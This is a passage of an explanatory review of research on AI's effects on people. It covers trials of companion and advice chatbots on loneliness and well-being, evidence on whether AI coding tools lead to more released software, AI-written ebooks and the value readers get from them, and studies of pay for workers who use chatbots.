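Some of the clearest evidence of benefit covers the minutes after a conversation. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to an AI companion app relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that the effect depended on how the chatbot behaved. A 15-minute conversation with a chatbot instructed to be useless did not reduce loneliness. A helpful but unemotional one reduced it a little, and a friendly, empathetic one reduced it most. Over a week of daily conversations, people still felt less lonely after each one.

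People can feel less lonely after each conversation and still be just as lonely at the end of the week. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia looked for a lasting change among about 300 students in their first term. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, messaged a supportive chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among the students who texted each other and by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups.

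UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot reduced students' negative mood and expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Li thinks it failed to reduce loneliness because students could receive support from it but couldn't give any back. Another possible reason is that a fellow student can become a friend on campus. After the study ended, students with a chatbot were more likely to continue than those with a journal. A company that counted return visits would therefore have ranked the chatbot higher, even though the two had done equally little to reduce loneliness.

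*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, though a trial this small could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. People who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more. This is weak evidence of harm, because the score counted helpful and harmful effects alike and the researchers did not control how humanlike people found the app.

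### Warm and cold versions of the same chatbot

Developers can make a chatbot warmer or more businesslike. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines how this choice affects people over a month. The researchers, most of them from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran two trials with 3,534 British adults.

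The researchers adjusted the warmth of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with a technique called a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a pattern of changes to these numbers that makes the model seek a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, expressing emotions, claiming experiences of its own and showing an interest in the user. Adding the pattern produced the warmest of five versions, and subtracting it produced the coldest. The three in between included the unaltered model. This method lets researchers vary warmth in measured steps, and users cannot easily undo it by asking the model to behave differently.

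In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and varied whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Ratings from a single conversation would therefore have overstated how much people preferred warmth in the long run. People did not find the warm versions more helpful at any stage.

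A chatbot's appeal and users' attachment to it both peaked at half the maximum dose of warmth and were lower at the full dose, perhaps because people are put off by a machine that claims a rich emotional life. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones tended to be warmer. The median model from 2025 corresponded to a dose of about 0.3, below the most appealing dose of 0.5, so a developer who went by appeal alone would still have had a reason to add warmth.

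### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes she no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. They measured wanting mainly by asking how sad people felt when conversations ended and whether they intended to seek AI companionship in future.

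Distress at parting averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. People who had used a warm version were also about 6 points more interested in AI companionship at the end of the month. Yet they enjoyed their conversations less over time and felt less understood. Someone in this position might keep opening the app, and her usage log would look the same as that of someone who enjoys it.

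The evidence on wanting is weaker than the evidence on liking. Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, and some sadness is normal at the end of a month's routine. Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of people reported wanting the chatbot more over time while liking it less. Random variation in the answers would put some people in this category anyway, so the comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. About one more person fell into the category for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the warm version also discussed personal matters.

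After four weeks, the researchers found no difference between people who used the warm and cold versions in emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being. The margin of error was only 0.05 SD either way. Social health, which covered loneliness and social connections, did not differ detectably either. People were in a slightly better mood after talking to the warm versions, but that advantage shrank over the month.

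The topic mattered a little more than the warmth. People who discussed personal matters for a month finished with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who discussed politics. To see whether this meant harm, the researchers compared both groups with people who had only one conversation. A month of personal conversations seemed to make no difference, while a month of political ones was associated with slightly better emotional health. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the month-long or single-conversation trial, so this comparison is only suggestive.

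### Advice that people follow

A chatbot could also improve people's lives by giving good advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

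This is weaker evidence that the advice was useful than it seems, because the chatbot also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed its advice. The researchers measured well-being with an index built from ten questionnaires. Right after the conversation, well-being was slightly lower among people who had discussed a personal issue, perhaps because hobbies are a more cheerful subject. By the follow-up, this difference had disappeared, and well-being in both groups was roughly back to its starting level.

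People who followed the advice felt better at the follow-up than people who did not, but this was equally true in the hobby group. Acting on a suggestion may be good for people whatever its topic, or people who were ready to make changes may already have been more likely to improve. Luettgau and colleagues also checked whether the flat average hid harm to a minority. Symptoms of depression or anxiety clearly worsened for about 6% to 8% of people in every group, and talking about a personal problem did not raise that share.

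In the trial, advice on personal problems did no more for well-being than a chat about hobbies. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether either conversation was better than none. A mood questionnaire may also miss much of the value of good advice. Someone who has a worrying symptom checked may be better off on most accounts of welfare, even if they are more anxious for the next two weeks. The quality of the advice therefore matters regardless of its effect on mood, especially since people followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. The researchers' review suggested that 0.09% of the model's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and a filter blocked these before anyone saw them.

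### Why heavy users are lonelier

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged over 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation significantly affected loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

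This does not show that heavy use harmed them, because the researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot but left the amount of use largely up to each person. Someone whose relationship has just ended may be lonelier than usual and talk to a chatbot more. Heavy users would then be lonelier on average even if the chatbot had no effect on them or gave them some relief. In the 2020 Facebook data, comparisons between heavier and lighter users sometimes had the wrong sign for a similar reason. In a news report reproduced in the MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang warned against concluding that more use is necessarily harmful. She also noted that the trial had no group without a chatbot.

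Following the same people for longer can help show which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. When people used chatbots socially more than before, they later reported more emotional isolation, and increases in isolation were also followed by more social use. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. He advised against calling the pattern a spiral, because something else in people's lives could be causing both.

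The result also depends on how the researchers measured isolation. When they used a single question, chatbot use predicted later isolation. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted feeling disconnected. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonely.

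*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict well-being at the end once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and later use. They did find an indirect link through later use. People who used the platform more at the start tended to use it more at the end, and heavier use at the end was associated with lower well-being.

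These indirect links are tiny. A person whose initial use was one SD above average would be expected to have well-being 0.02 to 0.03 SD lower a year later by this route, a drop from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The researchers also estimated a route through time spent with other people. Each extra SD of chatbot use at follow-up was associated with 0.17 SD less time with people in person, and each extra SD of that time was associated with about 0.14 SD higher well-being. The indirect link by this route is therefore about −0.02 (−0.17 × 0.14).

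Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that chatbots may displace human company. But they measured later chatbot use, time with other people and final well-being in the same survey. A person who became depressed during the year might have stopped seeing friends and turned to Character.AI because of it, which would produce the same pattern. They adjusted for starting well-being, but that does not account for changes in well-being during the year.

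The study also compared heavier and lighter users, including 108 who had stopped by the follow-up, and did not include people who had never used the platform. Most of the original participants (63%) did not return, mainly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but no correction can show what happened to the people who did not return.

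### A month of daily personal conversations

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half received no such instruction and carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the number of participants as 12,365, which makes this study by far the largest of the trials.

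The people who talked to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and reported more depressive feelings. They also ate dinner alone more often and spent less time in person with friends and family, although they rated the conversations enjoyable.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of harm than the link with heavy use in the MIT and OpenAI trial. The reports of eating dinner alone are also useful, because people are less likely to misjudge how often they ate alone than how lonely they felt. Still, participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected AI to make them lonelier. A trial this large can also detect effects too small to matter much to any one person, so the consistent direction of the results does not by itself show that the harm is large.

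It is also unclear how much of the effect came from AI. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation might sometimes prolong rumination or reinforce grievances, leaving someone a little less inclined to go out. Writing about one's problems in a journal every day might do the same, but the trial had no journal group to test this. In Kirk's trial, personal topics led to slightly worse emotional health than political ones, which suggests that the subject of the conversations may be part of the explanation. Being told to talk to a chatbot every day may also have affected people differently from choosing when to use one.

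### An app that encourages contact with other people

The best evidence of benefit over several weeks comes from Flourish, an app designed to encourage action and contact with other people. Its chatbot asks users how they feel, talks with them briefly and suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal, going for a walk or complimenting someone. In autumn 2024, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges either to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list (*AI for Proactive Mental Health*, 2026).

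By the sixth week, positive mood was 0.33 SD higher among students with the app than among those on the waiting list, enough to move a student from the middle of the waiting-list group to about its 63rd percentile. Students with the app also gained slightly more in belonging and resilience, and their loneliness fell a little faster. Their mindfulness held steady while it declined among students on the waiting list. Depression, anxiety, stress and negative mood did not differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because most of the students were already fairly healthy and used the app for only 5 to 20 minutes a week.

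There are several reasons to be cautious about these gains. The researchers tested about a dozen outcomes, and none of the improvements over time would remain significant after a strict correction for testing that many. Cachia and colleagues also acknowledge that students given a well-being app may expect to feel better and answer accordingly, while students on a waiting list know they are getting nothing new. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. A third, Julian De Freitas, who also led the research on AI companions and loneliness, advises the company and owns shares in it. The researchers who recruited the students and collected the data had no such ties.

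Osmonbekov reports that loneliness declined among nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to a chatbot in a New York pilot programme, but mentions no comparison group. Loneliness can fall for other reasons, as it did among the students on the Flourish waiting list. Even so, older people who live alone may gain more from a chatbot than students or working adults, and may have less human company for it to displace.

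Chatbots for treating mental illness also need separate trials, because their users start with symptoms that can improve. Luettgau and colleagues describe active research on products for depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts, but say that researchers have not agreed on how well these work in the long term. Most of the trials above tested general-purpose or companion chatbots on people from the general population, so their results provide little evidence about how specialised products affect patients.

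### What separates the gains from the null results

| Trial | Period of use | What the comparison group did | Main result for well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Up to a week | Talked to a person, watched videos or did other activities | Less loneliness straight after use |
| Li's trial, from 404 Media | Two weeks | Texted a fellow student, or kept a journal | Less benefit than a fellow student, the same as a journal |
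| Guingrich and Graziano | Three weeks | Played word games | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Used colder versions of the chatbot | No detectable difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Used other modes or discussed other topics | No significant difference |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation | Discussed hobbies with the chatbot | No lasting difference |
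| Fréget and colleagues | Four weeks | Carried on as usual | Worse |
| Cachia and colleagues | Six weeks | Waited for the app | Better mood and slightly less loneliness, no change in depression or anxiety |

The studies disagree partly because they measured effects at different times. The companion study found relief within minutes. Li's students also felt better after talking to the chatbot, but after two weeks they were no less lonely than students who kept a journal.

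The comparison groups explain more of the null results. Everyone in the trials by Kirk, Fang and Luettgau used a chatbot, so the null results show only that different ways of using one had about the same effect. They could all have helped, or all have harmed. The earlier three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots did find a small difference in satisfaction with social contact, but its main comparison was also with another chatbot.

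The remaining two trials, the French trial and the Flourish trial, both compared people who used AI with people who carried on much as before, but they reached opposite results. A weak comparison group might exaggerate the benefits of Flourish, but it cannot explain why the French participants got worse. The most plausible explanation is that the chatbots had different effects on how people spent the rest of their time. Flourish took a few minutes a week and suggested activities with other people, whereas the French participants talked to the chatbot about personal matters every day and ended up seeing friends and family less.

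The two trials also differed in other ways, including country, age and the researchers' financial interests, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Testing it would require randomly assigning people to two versions of the same chatbot, only one of which encouraged them to spend time with other people. A third group without the chatbot would show whether either version was better than no chatbot.

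## Does work done faster with AI become output that people use?

AI can also improve people's lives indirectly, through what others make with it. Someone who never uses a coding assistant may still benefit from one if it helps programmers make software she uses. This requires programmers to finish tasks faster, those tasks to add up to products, and the products to reach people who benefit from them. The gain can shrink at any of these steps. Researchers know most about how this works in software, because programming tools and app stores record much of the process automatically.

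### Feeling faster and being faster

Programmers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In early 2025 METR, which tests what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced programmers for a trial on their own open-source projects. According to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers thought it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The error of about 40 percentage points still matters, because many claims about AI and productivity rely on people's own estimates.

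METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why it gave no clear answer. For the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18%, with a margin of error from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, it estimated a 4% cut, with a margin from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

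METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, mainly because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to join a trial that would take it away for half their tasks, although lower pay than in the first trial probably also put people off. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. For example, a programmer might have nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without it and two with it. AI cuts her total time from 38 hours to 20, but if she holds back the tenth task, the trial would show no effect.

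Time also became harder to measure. Some programmers gave a job to an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by itself, and worked on something else while it ran. They found it hard to say how long the first job had taken them.

Researchers can get around people's refusal to work without AI by comparing a newer model with an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered a single task and had no group without AI, so it measures the progress between the two models but not how much either one adds to unaided work.

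### Doing more of what AI makes cheap

Finishing tasks faster is worth less than it seems if people fill the time they save with less important tasks. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

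Both sets of answers could be right, as METR (2026) explains in a note on how AI changes which tasks people choose. In one example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and making code changes, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents a day | 4 | 4 |
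| Code changes a day | 0.8 | 4 |
| Hours to do the old day's work | 8 | 4.8 |
| Hours to do the new day's work | 24 | 8 |

The engineer can truthfully say that her current work would have taken three times as long without AI. But she takes on so many code changes only because AI has made them quicker. She does the work she used to do 1.7 times as fast (8 / 4.8). Suppose the value of a day's work is the square root of (documents × code changes), so that a lot of one can't fully make up for a lack of the other. The value of her day then rises from about 1.8 to 4, a factor of 2.2.

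METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved suggests. For example, a researcher might build an interactive data dashboard that would once have taken weeks, even though her project hardly needs it.

The survey is weak evidence that value rose as much as people said. Only about 2% of those METR emailed responded, and people may misjudge value as badly as the programmers in the first trial misjudged time. METR examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The survey also defined value as what respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable, which may differ from what helps the people who use the results.

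### From code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the main website for sharing and collaborating on code. GitHub records each stage of the work. A programmer saves a set of changes as a commit, then submits her commits in a pull request so that others can review the changes and accept them into the project. From time to time, someone packages the project as a release, a numbered version for people to use.

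The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. Supervised agents write and edit code while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents take on a whole task and submit a pull request. The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after people adopted each tool.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three added up |
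|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

The programmers chose when to adopt a tool, and people often try new tools when they are about to do a lot of work. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a programmer from exactly one year earlier who had been similarly active over the preceding twelve weeks and had also just made a pull request. They used the earlier year because people who seemed not to use AI in the same year as the adopter might have been using it privately. If an adopter goes from 10 commits a week to 22 while her match goes from 10 to 11, the estimated effect is 120% minus 10%,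 or 110%.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to two tools without AI. Commits rose briefly when people bought a paid GitHub subscription, then returned to normal. Among people who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, commits settled about 23% higher, though some of that may be a real benefit of Docker. Part of the AI effects could therefore come from people adopting tools during busy periods, but this probably doesn't explain most of a 109% increase.

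The combined 180% figure adds up estimates from different people, some of whom adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others agents in 2025. It also averages percentages, so occasional programmers count as much as prolific ones. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. The estimate for releases could be too low because it leaves out autonomous agents and anyone who had not published a release in the weeks before adopting the tool. Still, the effect on releases is also smaller than the effect on writing code when autocomplete and supervised agents are measured separately, so adding up different groups cannot be the reason for the gap.

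### Why more code produces few extra releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines material from the previous stage with human work, such as checking code or deciding what to build. Suppose AI multiplies the material by A and the amount of human work stays the same. With the values that best fit the autocomplete results, the next stage's output is multiplied by:

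(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 means that a 1% increase in material raises the next stage's output by about 0.75%. The power of −3 comes from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, as with buses and drivers, so extra code would be useless without extra review. At 1 or above, enough code could make up for any shortage of review. A value of 0.25 is close to the fixed-proportions case.

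| Increase in code | Output after one human stage | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +43% | +25% | +17% |
| 10 times | +59% | +32% | +20% |
| Unlimited | +59% | +32% | +20% |

Once code is ten times as plentiful, more of it adds almost nothing, because human work then limits production. For autocomplete, the model gives an increase in releases of about 9%, fairly close to the 10% the study measured. But the model has two adjustable numbers fitted to five results, so it is only suggestive evidence of how software production works. It also holds human effort fixed at each stage, whereas a programmer who writes less code could spend the time reviewing instead.

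The limit is not permanent either. Supervised agents increased the number of files, commits and pull requests by much more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code, presumably because they also help with later stages. If AI takes over more of the reviewing and testing, more of the gain should reach finished products.

GitHub's public projects leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves and their customers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied such software at 718 firms by comparing early adopters of AI with firms that adopted it later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The firms did not finish significantly more issues (pieces of work tracked until the code is in use) or whole projects, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

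One possible explanation is that each issue had become larger, but Chen and Stratton predicted how long the issues would take an engineer and found no sign of this. They found that reviews took longer and drew more comments, and that reviewers sent more code back for changes. This is consistent with the bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues inferred from public projects.

AI research is a partial exception, and its product is easier to measure. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Discussing this report, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieves, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

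A later METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's progress. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with results between 1.1 and 2.9 times depending on the method. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration to AI. A doubling is a large gain in a finished product, though much smaller than the increase in code. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative.

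### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured by accepted pull requests per engineer, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers there. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

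He and his colleagues found little sign that developers gamed this public target, for instance by splitting one change into several. The typical change grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than changes overall. Output barely moved when the company announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when she first used AI and kept growing as she used it more. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same month gives an effect of about 1.46 times, smaller than the raw doubling, and even this is uncertain because developers decided when and how much to use AI.

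The share of changes that the company later reversed did not increase either. However, reversals mostly reflect faults that someone notices soon, and the company had changed how it looked for faults. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

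The company therefore got past the review bottleneck mostly by handing reviews over to AI, though each human reviewer also handled about twice as many pull requests as before. This is a real gain if the AI reviewers are as good as the people they replaced. Otherwise, the company may later find security holes or code that is hard to maintain, which He and colleagues could not measure. They also did not measure what the extra code accomplished. Pull requests are an intermediate product, so their doubling at this company is compatible with the much smaller increases in finished work elsewhere.

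### From release to use

Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps and measured how much people used them. Apple's App Store added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new apps on the Google Play Store recovered modestly after a long decline.

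But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the three stores. Demirer and colleagues measured use by ratings on Apple's store and by downloads on the other two. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86% during 2025, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads grew from 18% to 31%.

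The additional apps may be worse, or people may not have time to find and try so many. The data fit both explanations, and either would mean that the extra apps have benefited few people so far. Demirer and colleagues also considered whether people were switching to apps that suit them better, which would help them without raising total use. They rejected this because so many new apps had hardly any users. That is good evidence that people aren't switching to the typical new app, but a few much better ones could still make a difference.

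Three months is also a short time for an app to attract users. Counting new apps misses improvements to existing ones and programs people write only for themselves or their colleagues. Some of AI's benefits may come from this uncounted work, since a program with a single user can be worth writing when it takes an afternoon instead of a month.

### How weak books can add some value

Books are a clearer example of how a surge in mostly unwanted products can still help consumers. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) studied English-language ebooks on Amazon, where new titles rose from about 100,000 a month before mid-2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. They ran previews of about 48,000 books through software that detects AI-written text. The software found almost none before 2023, but by 2025 it found some in more than half of new books.

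Reimers and Waldfogel measured a book's use by its number of ratings, which closely tracks sales, and adjusted for how long the book had been on sale. By this measure, average use fell. AI books received about 61% fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month. Most of the gap arose because less successful and first-time authors were more likely to use AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, 35% to 40% of the gap remained.

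Readers can gain even when average quality falls, because they choose which books to read. Suppose 1,000 new books come out each month and 100 are worth reading. AI adds another 2,000, of which 40 are worth reading. The share worth reading drops from 10% to less than 5%, but readers have 140 good books to choose from instead of 100. Something similar seems to have happened on Amazon. In categories where releases grew fastest, the 200 most-used new books each month were no more popular than before, but books further down the ranking, such as the 700th, were more popular than books at the same rank used to be.

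To estimate what this was worth to readers, Reimers and Waldfogel used a standard economic model that infers how much people like a book from how many choose it. When new books are a small part of what people could buy, the model gives approximately:

surplus with AI books / surplus without them = (use of all new books / use of human-written new books)^(1 − s)

Here surplus means consumer surplus from that year's new books, and s measures how similar readers find books. If s is close to 1, a new book mostly attracts readers who would have been nearly as happy with another, so it adds little surplus. The researchers took s = 0.443 from their earlier work. If AI books increase the use of new books by 13%, for instance, surplus rises by about 7% (1.13^0.557 ≈ 1.07).

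| Year of release | Gain in consumer surplus from AI books |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.44% |
| 2024 | 3.26% |
| 2025 | 7.23% |

The 2025 figure would be 9.8% with s = 0.25 and 3.2% with s = 0.75. Readers gained under all of these assumptions, but far less than one might expect from the tripling of releases. Authors who had been publishing before AI also released more books after 2023, so there is no sign that the newcomers drove them out.

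The calculation may overstate the gain because it assumes that no book containing AI would have been written without it, though some authors would have written theirs anyway. It also leaves out the time readers spend sorting through weak books and the disappointment of buying one. But the gap in use between AI and human-written books narrowed from 2023 to 2025, and the comparison of books by the same author suggests that better technology was the main reason. Later books may therefore add more to the gain.

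Timing may partly explain the difference between apps and books. AI books added less than half a percent to readers' surplus in their first year, and coding agents came into wide use only in 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated how many ratings each book would have after six years, which allows more time for slow sellers than the three months given to each app.

Counting ratings misses the benefit authors get from publishing. Someone who always wanted to see her novel in print may be better off even if nobody buys it. But if she wanted to write it herself, as Nozick's would-be novelist did, a book that AI wrote for her would not satisfy that desire.

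## Are workers and students better off when AI raises their output?

When AI raises workers' output, the gain can go to the workers, their employer or its clients. Suppose Maria, the consultant, uses the time her chatbot saves to write ten reports a week instead of eight. If clients pay $500 a report, she brings in $5,000 a week, up from $4,000. Her firm could pay her the extra $1,000 or keep it. If rival firms use the same chatbot, competition may push the price down to $400, so that her firm is back to $4,000 and its clients get more reports for the same money. Her output per hour is the same in each case, and would also be the same if she still wrote eight reports and took a day off, so a productivity figure can't show whether she is better off.

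### Who gained in customer support

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents at a large company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and that the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review that covers an earlier version of the study, adds that the most skilled agents gained little. Weaker agents seemed to learn from the assistant to write to customers more like the stronger ones.

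The employer's gain is the easiest to see. Suppose an agent earns $20 an hour and resolves two issues an hour, so each issue costs $10 in wages. At 2.3 issues an hour, the cost falls to $8.70, and the employer keeps the difference unless it raises pay or lowers its prices. Customers sounded more positive, but Fruits and Stout report that customer satisfaction stayed about the same.

Far fewer of the newer agents left, which suggests that they benefited too. People think harder about quitting a job than about closing an app, so staying is fairly good evidence of what they prefer. It isn't conclusive, since attrition also falls when managers dismiss fewer struggling newcomers.

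The best agents may have done less well. The assistant helped weaker colleagues catch up, which could reduce the bonus of anyone rewarded for staying ahead. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, which found that AI disrupted the work of top performers. The AI also improved how agents dealt with customers, but not how well they resolved problems.

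### Pay and hours in Denmark

Danish records provide some of the best evidence on whether such gains raise people's pay. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed about 25,000 workers in late 2024 and linked their answers to official data on earnings, hours and occupation. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. The paper compared changes in pay among chatbot users with changes among similar non-users. If users' pay had risen by 7% since ChatGPT's launch and non-users' by 6%, the estimated effect would be one percentage point.

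The study found that chatbots had no effect on earnings, hours or wages after two years, with margins of error that rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users, for people who reported large productivity gains, and for people whose employers encouraged chatbot use and invested in it.

One reason is that the gains were small. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated that workers saved an average of 3% of their time, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. If workers had received all of this as pay, their earnings would have risen by only about 3%. The later estimates rule out earnings increases above 2%, so workers received at most about two thirds of the gain as pay.

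Fewer than 10% of chatbot users said they used the time they saved for extra breaks or leisure. Most (85%) said they put it into other tasks, and about 30% said they spent more time on the same tasks.

Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to change occupation, often into IT support or office work, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Too few users switched to raise average earnings. Those who did may also have been more ambitious to begin with, so chatbots may not have caused all of the faster growth.

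The Danish comparison would miss anything that affected users and non-users equally, such as a fall in the going rate for bookkeeping. The records also end in December 2024, when chatbots could do much less than they can now. Fruits and Stout describe a more recent American study by Jonathan Hartley and co-authors that found small positive effects on wages.

People who charge by the job may keep more of the gain, at least for a while. In a trial with 300 professional translators, Ali Merali found that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised translators' earnings per minute by 16%. Less skilled translators gained about four times as much as more skilled ones. In an open market, a freelancer would keep this gain only until rivals with the same tool cut their prices.

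### Better work or more of it?
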